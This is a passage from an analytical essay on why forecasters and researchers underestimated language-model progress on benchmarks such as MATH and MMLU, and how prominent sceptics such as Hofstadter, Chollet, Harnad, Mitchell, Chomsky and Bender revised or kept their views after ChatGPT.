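The AAAI survey also asked about two of the older theoretical objections. Respondents could choose which topics to answer on, and slightly over 55 percent, about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. Of these, 61.8 percent put the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning at 50 percent or more, and 24.8 percent put it at 75 percent or more. The other 38.2 percent put it at 25 percent or less, so the options seem to have come in steps of 25. The most popular option was the middle one, chosen by about 37 percent, but someone with no firm opinion would also be likely to choose it.

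This is a stronger claim than the one that split NLP researchers in half in 2022, because a mostly neural system could still need expert-designed biases for some problem. It also sounds more like a prediction, since it implies that a network with no logic engine would fall short of human reasoning. But nobody has said how to measure what percentage of a system is symbolic. A respondent who counted a model's own written steps or programs as symbolic, as Marcus does in part, could give a high figure and not be surprised by anything reasoning models have done since.

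The same respondents defined reasoning fairly loosely. While 56.9 percent said it must involve several steps, only 37.4 percent said it must guarantee correct results, and 23.7 percent that it must use a formal system and solver. By these standards, a language model that works through a problem and sometimes gets it wrong could still be reasoning. AAAI's panel seems to have been disappointed by this, and suggested an effort to better communicate the importance of formal methods.

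Of the 31 percent of respondents who answered about embodiment, the idea that intelligence requires a body that acts in the world, 75 percent agreed that it was important for the future of AI research. The panel acknowledges that people interested in the topic were more likely to answer. The report's chapter on the subject generalizes LeCun's argument about the object on a table, and adds that an agent can get such everyday knowledge only by interacting with the world. But it also says that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to building embodied agents that perform as well as people.

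### Polls that asked for dates

Surveys of AI researchers' expectations go back at least to 1972, when Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Most later surveys focused on when machines would match people, and few asked why. A partial exception is a 2012–13 poll by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which covered four groups with different theoretical backgrounds, including people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and people at a conference on AGI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposting of their paper, reports that each group's median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence fell between 2040 and 2050. That suggests background made only a modest difference, but the groups were small and also differed in other ways, such as who chose to reply.

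*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains why a single question about scaling cannot show what people expect. It separates whether scaling will keep improving models from whether those improvements will add up to general intelligence. According to the review, both sides of the scaling debate expect benchmark scores to keep rising, and disagree mainly about whether the gains will carry over to novel tasks. A researcher who expects progress to stop next year and one who expects a decade of rapid progress that still falls short of AGI would make opposite forecasts, but both would have answered in the AAAI survey that scaling was unlikely to produce AGI.

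## How much of the missed forecasts theoretical doubt explains

The surveys don't show whether people who doubted that language models would reason also expected less of them. Participants in forecasting contests in 2021 and 2022 gave numerical forecasts, and they predicted far less progress on tests of mathematics and knowledge than occurred. But people with no theory of language also make low forecasts, so we can't tell from the size of the errors whether theoretical doubt caused them.

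### Two exams

In August 2021 Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters according to how accurate their probabilities are. Its forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025. On MATH, the set of competition problems, computer science undergraduates had scored between 40 and 90 percent. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, and random guessing gets about 25 percent. When the contest began, the best scores were about 7 percent on MATH and 44 percent on MMLU.

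| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying deliberately altered images) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tail of the forecasters' predictions. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, which reviewed the record in 2023, they had considered it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20 percent on MATH. Lack of effort does not explain these misses well. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

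The MATH forecast missed entirely because of Minerva, a language model for mathematics and science that Google published on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Until then the record had stood at about 7 percent, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high.

Google made Minerva by training PaLM, its largest language model, further on mathematical text. PaLM on its own scored 8.8 percent on MATH. The extra training raised this to 33.6 percent, and taking the model's most common answer from many attempts at each problem raised it to 50.3 percent. So someone in 2021 who trusted scaling completely, and forecast MATH from size alone, would have predicted about 9 percent. The benchmark's creators, including Steinhardt, had done roughly that calculation, and wrote that accuracy rose so slowly with size that substantial progress would need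 better algorithms. Their forecast extrapolated from measurements and made no claim about what networks can do in principle. It was nearly right, except that they didn't foresee that the better methods would take only about a year and a half.

Doubt about scaling is a more plausible explanation for the missed forecast on MMLU. DeepMind's Chinchilla set the record, and it was an ordinary text predictor trained on nearly five times as much text as GPT-3. Someone who trusted scaling had good reason to expect more than the forecast 57 percent.

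In 2022, Steinhardt thought typical machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters. He considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues, yet he had publicly said that the MATH forecasts predicted surprisingly fast progress, and they turned out to be much too slow. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This is weak evidence, since no other researcher had recorded a numerical forecast. A year later he partly retracted his claim about typical researchers, after seeing that AI experts who made formal forecasts had done fairly well. He explained that he had based it on views he heard in hallway conversations.

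### Experts and superforecasters

The best comparison between experts and other forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The rest were experts, some in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what eventually happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

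| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Result on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Result on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An event given a 25 percent chance should happen a quarter of the time. By that standard, the experts' forecasts on the first three rows were not bad, but the superforecasters' forecasts were. The four outcomes are not independent, though, because the same faster progress produced all of them.

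If researchers' theories were the main cause of low forecasts, we would expect the people who knew those theories best to make the lowest ones. In the existential risk tournament, the generalists made lower forecasts than the experts, and nothing suggests that the generalists cared whether grammar is innate or whether text can teach meaning. This is evidence against the theoretical explanation, but it is not decisive, because the experts were not a sample of linguists and cognitive scientists. People who join such a tournament are more likely than most researchers to expect powerful AI, so the comparison leaves out many of the people whose doubts this explanation is about.

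Some of the superforecasters' error probably came from not knowing recent results. When they first forecast the best MATH score for 2024, around July 2022, their 95th percentile was 55 percent. Minerva scored 50.3 percent at about the same time. By the final round in the autumn, they had raised their forecasts a great deal. One participant has written that he declined to forecast MMLU because he knew GPT-4's score months before OpenAI published it. Nobody outside the laboratories could have known that score, whatever they believed about neural networks.

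The tournament's participants, though cautious about AI, overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, specialists expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. So the AI experts may have done better partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, and not because they had better theories. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports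 that experts and superforecasters did about equally well over all 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

### What the forecasters wrote

The tournament's organizers asked each team to explain its forecasts in writing. Rose Hadshar, working with the institute, published many extracts from these rationales, and some cite the theoretical doubts. One team reported that many experts thought "we will not get to AGI with current methods" and that some other breakthrough was necessary. Another wrote that deep learning, and Transformers in particular, might have basic limitations that more data and computation could not fix. A third wrote, "The current AI research is a dead end for AGI." Some members of one team thought that progress would require a better understanding of human mental processes. This is the closest the extracts come to the arguments of Fodor or Lake.

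The forecasters mostly held these doubts second-hand, writing that experts doubted scaling rather than arguing from compositionality or symbol grounding themselves. Doubt may therefore have spread from researchers to generalists by reputation, without anyone weighing the arguments. But enthusiasm spread the same way. One team noted that the scaling hypothesis had recently become more popular, which made short timelines more credible. Hadshar lists the teams' arguments about AI risk, with the possibility that scaling laws will fail on one side and the possibility that they will hold on the other.

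The doubts about scaling in the extracts also appear under different questions from the ones the forecasters got wrong, namely when general AI would arrive and whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The superforecasters gave a median chance of 1 percent that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, and the five AI experts who answered gave 9 percent. In the one available extract about MATH, a forecaster cites the results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress.

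Teams also gave many reasons for slow progress that did not rest on a theory of what networks can learn:

- Past predictions about AI, such as Ray Kurzweil's, had usually been too optimistic.
- Spending on training could not go on growing at the same rate, because it would soon exceed the budgets of even the largest companies.
- Most human behaviour is not in digital form, so there would be no data to learn it from.
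- A curve that is about to flatten looks exactly like one that isn't, so nobody can tell when the growth will stop.
- The question about advanced AI required a single system to pass four quite different tests, and perhaps nobody would try to build one.

Someone could accept these points without having an opinion about Chomsky or Searle. The point about the flattening curve is close to the doubters' conclusion, but it comes from the history of machine learning, where earlier methods had also improved rapidly before reaching their limits.

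### Two forecasters who expect 23 percent

A single number conceals whether a theory lies behind it. Imagine two forecasters who have to predict the best score on a reasoning test a year from now. Ana thinks that networks probably can't reason. She gives a 70 percent chance to a plateau at a score of 12 percent, and a 30 percent chance that she is wrong and the score will rise to 50. Her median forecast, the value with half of her probability on either side, is 12 percent. Her mean is

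0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 50 = 23.4 percent

Ben has no theory. He cautiously extends the recent trend, which gives him a normal distribution with a mean of 23 percent and a standard deviation of 6 points. Anyone who compares only their means will conclude that they agree.

Suppose the score turns out to be 50 percent. Ana gave this result a 30 percent chance, while Ben thought a score of 50 or more had about three chances in a million. A scoring rule that rewards people for the probability they gave to the outcome would put Ana far ahead, even though Ben's median was closer, off by 27 points compared with 38 for Ana's. Strong theoretical doubt harms a forecast less than confident extrapolation does, as long as the doubter leaves room for being wrong.

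Asking them more questions would easily distinguish them.

| Question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Median for next year | 12% | 23% |
| Chance of a score above 40% | 30% | About 0.2% |
| Median three years later | Still 12% | Higher each year |
| Median if developers use ten times the computation | Still 12% | Higher |
| Forecast after a model scores 25% | Jumps to about 50% | Rises a little |

The forecasts of 2021 resemble Ben's more than Ana's. Hypermind's forecasters expected 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022 and more than 50 percent by June 2025, so as a group they expected steady gains rather than a plateau. They gave almost no chance to a jump in the first year, whereas Ana would have given it a substantial chance. They were wrong about the timing, and even their 2025 forecast, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high, was too low. Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be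 the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which closed at the start of 2025, settled at 94.8 percent.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities and did not let them enter two separate peaks, so Ana could not have entered her real forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the best-known participants, said he would have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined several distributions, but that the actual MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. A group median can also hide a minority's forecast. If 70 people are sure of a plateau and 30 are sure of a rise, the median is the plateau. To find out how many people were like Ana, we would need each person's full distribution and their answers to questions like those in the table.

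### Underclaiming

The strongest argument that the field's attitudes lowered expectations came two months after Steinhardt's contest opened. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2021), a language researcher at New York University, argued that his colleagues were so wary of hype that they described systems as less capable than they were, and he identified four ways they did this.

Researchers reported the failures of old models as if they belonged to current ones. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding a misleading sentence to a passage made systems much worse at answering questions about it. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on ordinary passages and 39 on the altered ones. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the altered passages. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about neural networks, often without naming the model. Bowman's examples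 include a 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, who had also run the early tests of verb agreement.

New studies of models' weaknesses also lagged behind the latest models. Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that examined the weaknesses of pretrained models. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one set of Winograd pronoun puzzles, while DeBERTa, a newer model with almost the same design, got 96 percent right. Someone reading the latest papers in 2021 would have seen the failures of two- or three-year-old systems reported alongside the abilities of the best current ones.

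Bowman's third complaint was about how other researchers cited Bender and Koller. He accepted their argument under their definition of meaning, but pointed out that it doesn't predict how well a model will do on tasks that involve only text. Other researchers cited it as if it did, or as if Bender and Koller had shown a flaw in particular models. One group cited their claim that no model can learn meaning from form alone, then proposed a new way of training on form alone as a remedy. So an argument with no implications for performance led some researchers to lower their estimates of it, or at least to write as if they had.

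The fourth problem was adversarial test sets, which people build from questions that a particular model gets wrong. That model therefore scores zero, and similar models do badly, however capable they are. Some researchers still quoted these scores as measures of what language models can do.

Bowman warned that this would make it harder to forecast the effects of better systems and prepare for them. He also thought that some researchers might play down models to discourage companies from using them harmfully, and that this would backfire once the companies saw the models work. He acknowledged that hype was real, and probably worse in corporate publicity and the press.

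Bowman's paper is good evidence that published descriptions were too pessimistic, but weaker evidence that they changed anyone's forecasts, because he measured citations, not expectations, and his samples were small. His account also doesn't seem to fit the Hypermind forecasters, who were paid for accuracy and had no stake in the field's reputation. And in the 2022 survey of language researchers, respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling, which is hard to explain if the field's pessimism was more visible than its enthusiasm. Bowman's account probably fits researchers best, since they read the papers he describes, but few of them wrote down forecasts.

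### Other explanations

Forecasts could also have been too low for reasons unrelated to any theory of language. Forecasters may have expected companies to spend less on computation than they did, or to run short of training data. They may have overestimated the difficulty of the benchmarks. MMLU, for example, is multiple-choice, and text on the web covers most of its subjects. Forecasters may not have anticipated new methods, such as chain of thought, which Google's researchers published five months after Steinhardt's contest opened. Or they may have feared looking foolish, because people who wrongly predict rapid progress are seen, like Kurzweil, as having got carried away.

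Among the explanations other than theoretical doubt, low forecasts of spending have the best evidence. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost $100 million to $180 million. Epoch AI roughly estimates that pretraining GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, already cost $200 million. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the growth rates implied by the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates at the time. Superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year and experts by 6 to 20 percent, while Epoch's range was 34 to 91 percent. Over eight years, the superforecasters' rates would roughly double spending, while Epoch's would multiply it by between 10 and 180. A forecaster who accepted every claim in the scaling papers but thought budgets would barely grow would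 also have predicted slow progress.

Participants gave mostly business reasons for forecasting low spending. They wrote that major companies were cutting costs, that computation would get cheaper, and that a shortage of text would favour smaller models. Theoretical doubt may have had an indirect effect, since someone who thinks larger models won't be much better has a reason to expect companies not to pay for them. The experts also deferred to the superforecasters. They started with much higher spending forecasts and lowered them after the two groups talked.

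A separate set of forecasts suggests that forecasters were not pessimistic about AI in general. Open Philanthropy commissioned questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, and an analysis of the 69 settled by June 2023 found no overall bias (Open Philanthropy 2023). Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. The computing questions concerned hardware prices and the world's top supercomputers, not the cost of training runs, so the results don't contradict the evidence on spending. The benchmarks included images as well as text, and arguments about grammar and meaning don't explain why forecasters would underestimate progress on images.

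Surveys of AI researchers give some evidence to the contrary. Planned Obsolescence describes how Katja Grace asked machine-learning experts in 2016 and 2022 when AI would reach a list of milestones. The 2016 group overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated progress in language. The 2022 group expected AI to need years to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT did it within months. This pattern could reflect particular doubts about language, or it could be that language benefited more than robotics from the enormous amount of text on the web.

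### Has the bias gone?

Some registered forecasts soon improved. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, respectively. He made these forecasts without settling whether networks reason, mostly by listing possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimating how much each would add. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but missed MMLU badly for a second year. In the summer of 2022 their median MMLU forecast for 2023 was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt reckoned that combining two methods that were already public would have given 74.2 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent.

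By 2025 forecast errors on benchmarks were much smaller. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of that year. The benchmarks included RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, where a score of 1 matches a human expert), SWE-bench Verified (software repair), Cybench (computer security), OSWorld (use of ordinary computer programs) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics).

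| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Four of the five benchmark results were still above the median forecast, but two of those only slightly. The forecasters also judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. Ranges meant to contain the answer 80 percent of the time did so between 70 and 87 percent of the time on the benchmarks, but only 58 percent of the time on revenue.

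This does not clearly show that the old bias has gone, because the group was so different. Most respondents had found the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so few can have had strong doubts about neural networks. The timing also helped their forecasts, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the FrontierMath record went from 2 percent to about 25. Even these enthusiasts had not foreseen the jump, and their forecasts from before the announcement were well below the eventual result, while later ones were slightly too high.

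Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected them earlier, though chance could explain the difference. Both sides of the scaling debate expected scores to keep rising, so by 2025 a sceptic about general intelligence could still forecast test scores well.

The newest evidence comes from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' predictions with those that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the forecasts of an expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that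 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The systems appear to have matched them but not beaten them, so no one on the panel has been proved wrong yet. Still, the experts' date now looks late. The superforecasters had expected the least of AI in 2022, but they expected the most this time, when the subject was their own specialty.

### An estimate

These records allow a rough estimate of how much theoretical doubt contributed. On MATH, the 2022 forecast was 38 points too low. Confidence in size alone would not have improved it, so theoretical doubt could have mattered only by making forecasters discount new methods. A fair guess is that this explains about 4 points, and about 10 is the most that seems plausible. On MMLU, the forecast was 11 points too low. Larger training runs produced much of the gain, so doubts about scaling might explain about 5 points,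 or 8 at most. Together, that makes 9 of the 49 missing points, or about a fifth, though the evidence is compatible with anything from zero to nearly two fifths. Adding points from different tests is crude, and these guesses cover only paid forecasters in one contest.

Theoretical doubt may explain a larger share of the error in long-range forecasts, because those are the forecasts for which people cited doubts about scaling. Most of those questions can't be settled before 2030. Bowman's examples and the MATH sceptic's remark suggest that theoretical doubt may have been the main cause of error among ordinary researchers in 2021, but without their numerical forecasts nobody can say how wrong they were.

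A better measurement would take fairly little effort. An organizer could ask researchers whether they think networks can learn to reason, and then ask the same people for full probability distributions over next year's scores, spending and release dates. If doubters and believers gave the same spending forecasts but different score forecasts, theoretical doubt would explain the difference. If they differed mainly on spending, the doubts would matter less than their views on what companies will pay for.

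## How the doubters changed their views after ChatGPT

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, several well-known doubters have revised their expectations of what language models would do, and a few have revised their estimates of how soon machines would match people. Hardly any have given up a theory of mind or language. Most of the theorists behind these doubts never entered a forecasting contest, so nobody can score them, but they published dated statements, and many commented again after the release.

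### Hofstadter

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, made the most public reversal. He is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, formal systems and self-reference. He never shared Searle's view that a program cannot think, because he regards the brain as a physical object that a computer could in principle imitate, but he thought that doing so would take a very long time.

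In January 2018 Hofstadter criticized Google Translate in The Atlantic, writing that it "doesn't even know that words stand for things" (quoted by the columnist David Brooks in *'Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed'*, 2023). According to the article's subtitle, simple tests show that the program is "a long way from real understanding" (reproduced in Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate*, 2018).

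In June 2022 Douglas Hofstadter wrote about GPT-3 in The Economist, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked it absurd questions. GPT-3 answered that the record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a grain of salt would break the Andromeda galaxy into infinitely many parts. Hofstadter called it "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea, and concluded that there were no concepts behind its answers. He thought that a system that could also see, hear and act might one day recognize absurd questions, but that consciousness was at least decades away.

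A year later, in *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, Hofstadter said he used to think it would take hundreds of years for a machine to come anywhere near the human mind. Now he wavered between five years, 20 years, and having no idea. He was frightened and described his core beliefs as collapsing.

He reached this conclusion from a theory he already held. In the 1960s he had written a program that produced random grammatical sentences, and had wondered why his own words had meaning when the program's did not. He decided that symbols have meaning when they follow something in the real world consistently over a long time. The program's words did not do this, but ChatGPT's often do, although it had recently offered him a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails for n = 1. By his own standard he therefore had to grant its words some meaning.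 He thought that meaning implied ideas, that ideas implied thinking, and that thinking implied some degree of consciousness. He called the opinion that chatbots only bat meaningless symbols about "misleading and misled". Bender and Koller could not have reasoned this way, because on their definition no amount of consistency within text connects a word to the world.

He was also surprised that anything deep could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. Signals do travel one way in a single pass through the network, but a chatbot also takes its own earlier words as input when producing the next one. The system as a whole therefore contains a loop, so the result should perhaps have surprised him less.

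ChatGPT was only one cause of Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he had voiced fears about AI in private since at least 2014. In a 2019 book, his former doctoral student Melanie Mitchell describes how he told a room of Google engineers in May 2014 that he was terrified. He was afraid that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be easy to produce. His published essays of 2018 and 2022 gave little sign of this fear, so anyone relying on them would have thought he was more confident than he was.

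Hofstadter has not become an enthusiast either. In a July 2023 essay, quoted in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities. In July 2025 he replied to a reader who believed that a chatbot had become conscious, and Marcus published the reply in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* Hofstadter found nothing in the reader's material that resembled genuine thinking, and compared such passages to regurgitated science fiction. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 remarks about meaning leading to thinking. But he was judging one genre of chatbot prose, after receiving dozens of examples, and he did not take back his estimate of how soon machines might overtake people.

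### Chollet

Chollet's statements are easier to compare because he had built a test. In a 2017 essay he wrote that more layers and training data would only superficially relieve the limits of deep learning. In June 2024 he was still telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models mostly memorized. He also said that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years.

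When o3 passed François Chollet's ARC puzzles in December 2024, he announced the result himself and called it a genuine breakthrough. He said o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks, which earlier GPT models could not do, and that people would have to update their intuitions about AI. He added that o3 was not a general intelligence, since it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. During 2025 he said his estimate of the time left until general intelligence had fallen from about ten years to about five.

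Chollet kept his definition of intelligence, and o3 gave him no reason to drop it. He had long argued that a system would need to search for a program to solve each new task, and he suggested that o3 did this by searching through possible chains of thought. OpenAI's researchers described o3 more simply, as a language model with more reinforcement learning. If they are right, Chollet underestimated what further training could do for the kind of network he had dismissed six months earlier, though he was right that such a network would not pass his test by answering at once.

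### Pearl and Lake

Pearl said in 2018 that all the impressive achievements of deep learning amounted to curve fitting. In a 2023 interview with Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association, he acknowledged that language models had gotten around the limits he had described, because the people who wrote their training texts already had causal models of the world. His theorem still holds, but he changed his view of what it implies for a system trained on text.

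Lake revised his expectations by running new experiments. In 2017 he and Baroni had reported that networks failed to recombine words, but by 2023 they had a network that did so after the right training. He had also argued in 2017 that people learn quickly because they have "start-up software", such as intuitive physics. In a 2024 paper in Science, Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a fairly generic network on about 61 hours of video, along with the words people spoke to the child who recorded it. The child wore a camera now and then between the ages of six and 25 months. The network learned to associate pictures with words heard at the same moment. It picked the picture that matched a word from a set of four about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

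The words were mostly names of things that the child often saw, such as "ball" and "crib", so the experiment provides little evidence about verbs or grammar. But it shows that a learner with no built-in theory of objects can ground some words using a small part of one child's experience. Lake had never claimed that this was impossible, but the result weakens the case that start-up software is required, at least for the first nouns.

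### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad has tried to explain why ChatGPT performs so well if his theory is right. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) presents his ideas as a long conversation with GPT-4. He writes that nobody can honestly deny being surprised by what ChatGPT can do, and that it is doing much better than "we would have expected". He still denies that it understands anything.

His argument builds on work that he and his colleagues did on dictionaries. In 1990 he had left open how many words a learner must connect to the world directly before the rest can come from definitions. Suppose a dictionary has five words:

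- Male: not female.
- Female: not male.
- Mare: a female horse.
- Stallion: a male horse.
- Horse: the animal whose female is a mare.

Every definition leads back to another word in the list. But someone who has learned "female" and "horse" by seeing horses can work out the other three. Mathematically, the task is to find the smallest set of words whose removal breaks every circle of definitions. For real dictionaries, Harnad's group found that about 1,000 words are enough. Many different sets of that size work, and all lie within a core of roughly a tenth of the dictionary. Harnad cautions that children learn far more words from experience than this minimum, and that adult dictionaries are a poor guide to the order in which children learn words.

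Harnad applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT, which he had already described in a blog post, *Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me* (2023), as "talking, but ABOUT nothing." Someone shipwrecked on an island full of mushrooms can learn which are edible by trial and error or from a companion's description, but the description helps only if they already know what words like "spotted" refer to. A model trained on text has not learned even the first 1,000 words by experience, so in Harnad's view no definition can ground any of the others. It can still explain new words to people, because they supply the grounding themselves.

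To explain the performance, he proposes that language contains regularities that help a learner once there is enough text, and he offers six candidates, which he calls hunches. He suspects, for example, that patterns resembling the things described may appear across an enormous number of sentences, even though the sentence "the cat is on the mat" does not look like a cat on a mat. These patterns would narrow down what the model is likely to write next. This fits the finding that Llama 2 represents the names of cities roughly as they lie on a map.

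The suggestion creates a difficulty for Harnad, because if large amounts of text have a structure that resembles the world, it is less obvious that a model trained on them has no grounding at all. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that text on this scale somehow mirrors the world, and that language models therefore understand what they write in an elementary sense. Harnad can reply that text can resemble the world without connecting a model to it, just as a map of an unknown country does not show its owner where the country is. How much this matters for what a model can do is a separate question, which his theory does not clearly settle.

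In a later blog post, *Doing and Feeling*, he still calls the models' skill with words remarkable and "so far unexplained". In a conversation on the same blog, he showed a chatbot a geometrical drawing and asked for the size of an angle, which was 155 degrees. The chatbot answered 50 and reached the right answer only after he had talked it through the figure at length. He blamed its lack of spatial grounding. One transcript is weak evidence, and the failure could equally have come from poor image reading, which a later model would improve.

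Harnad set out his standard for understanding in *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2000), where he ranked several versions of the Turing test. In the pen-pal version a machine must hold a conversation like a person's, and in the robotic version it must also act in the physical world as a person does. He now says that ChatGPT has only the verbal abilities. Harnad apparently also wrote a comment under the LessWrong post *Steven Harnad*, saying he would be convinced that a language model understands if it passed the robotic test, for a lifetime if need be.

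### Mitchell

Mitchell, who works on analogy and abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, has shifted her position but not reversed it. In her 2019 book, she recalls that in 2014 she expected no general, human-level AI within a century, while several Google researchers predicted it within 30 years. She also wonders whether she had underestimated the systems of the day. In 2020, in a passage that *Understanding AI* quotes, she wrote that AI systems miss the "rich meanings" that people draw on when they perceive, speak and reason.

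After ChatGPT's release, Mitchell tested models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles her group had sorted by concept, such as "inside" or "above". The puzzles were like Chollet's but simpler. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of them, while people solved about nine in ten. She and her co-authors concluded that GPT-4 lacked a robust, humanlike ability to form abstractions.

By 2025 reasoning models had caught up with people's scores on the text version. Her group then asked the models to state the rule they had used along with each answer. The best models often gave rules based on superficial features of the grids, such as the numbers that encoded the colours, and stated the intended rule considerably less often than people did. Mitchell's group concluded that scores alone may overestimate the models' abilities. On puzzles presented as images, the models' scores fell sharply, but some of their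 rules were better than those scores suggested.

She is a middle case, since she accepted that the scores had risen to the human level but also found a remaining measurable difference. Critics may complain that she asked for more once the models had passed, but she had said for years that abstraction was her subject, and the models could have done well on the new test.

### Chomsky, Bender and LeCun

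Others have not changed their conclusions. Whether this is stubbornness depends on what they had claimed, because better test scores need not change a theory of human language or meaning. The review *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that people often group different criticisms under the claim that language models lack understanding. It starts by dropping the word "understanding" to avoid a dispute about it, which helps separate claims about meaning from claims about ability.

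Chomsky published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in the New York Times on 8 March 2023 with the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. Most of the essay is about explanation, and it combines the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument with the newer objection about impossible languages. Improvements in ChatGPT's English would not affect this argument, but experiments on what networks find hard to learn do affect it.

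However, the essay also makes a claim about ability. It says that such programs may misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Readers who put the sentence to ChatGPT reported that it chose the right meaning. Chomsky and his co-authors could easily have run this test. OpenAI released GPT-4 six days after the essay appeared. Chomsky had a stroke that June and has made no public statement about later models, so his silence doesn't show whether his views changed.

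In a May 2023 blog post, Bender restated her theory almost unchanged. She asked readers to imagine sitting in the National Library of Thailand without knowing any Thai, after someone has removed every book with pictures or with text in another language. With unlimited time, a reader could learn which words tend to follow which, but in her view not what they mean. In 2025 she told Quanta Magazine that she considered the field's shift towards chatbots a dead end. *The AI Con*, which she published the same year with the sociologist Alex Hanna, is mainly about the harm done by AI products and the hype around them.

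GPT-4's abilities cannot refute her claim about meaning, but the 2020 paper's prediction about sums still failed. Anyone who also wants to defend the paper's claim about performance needs to say what a text-only model will still be unable to do.

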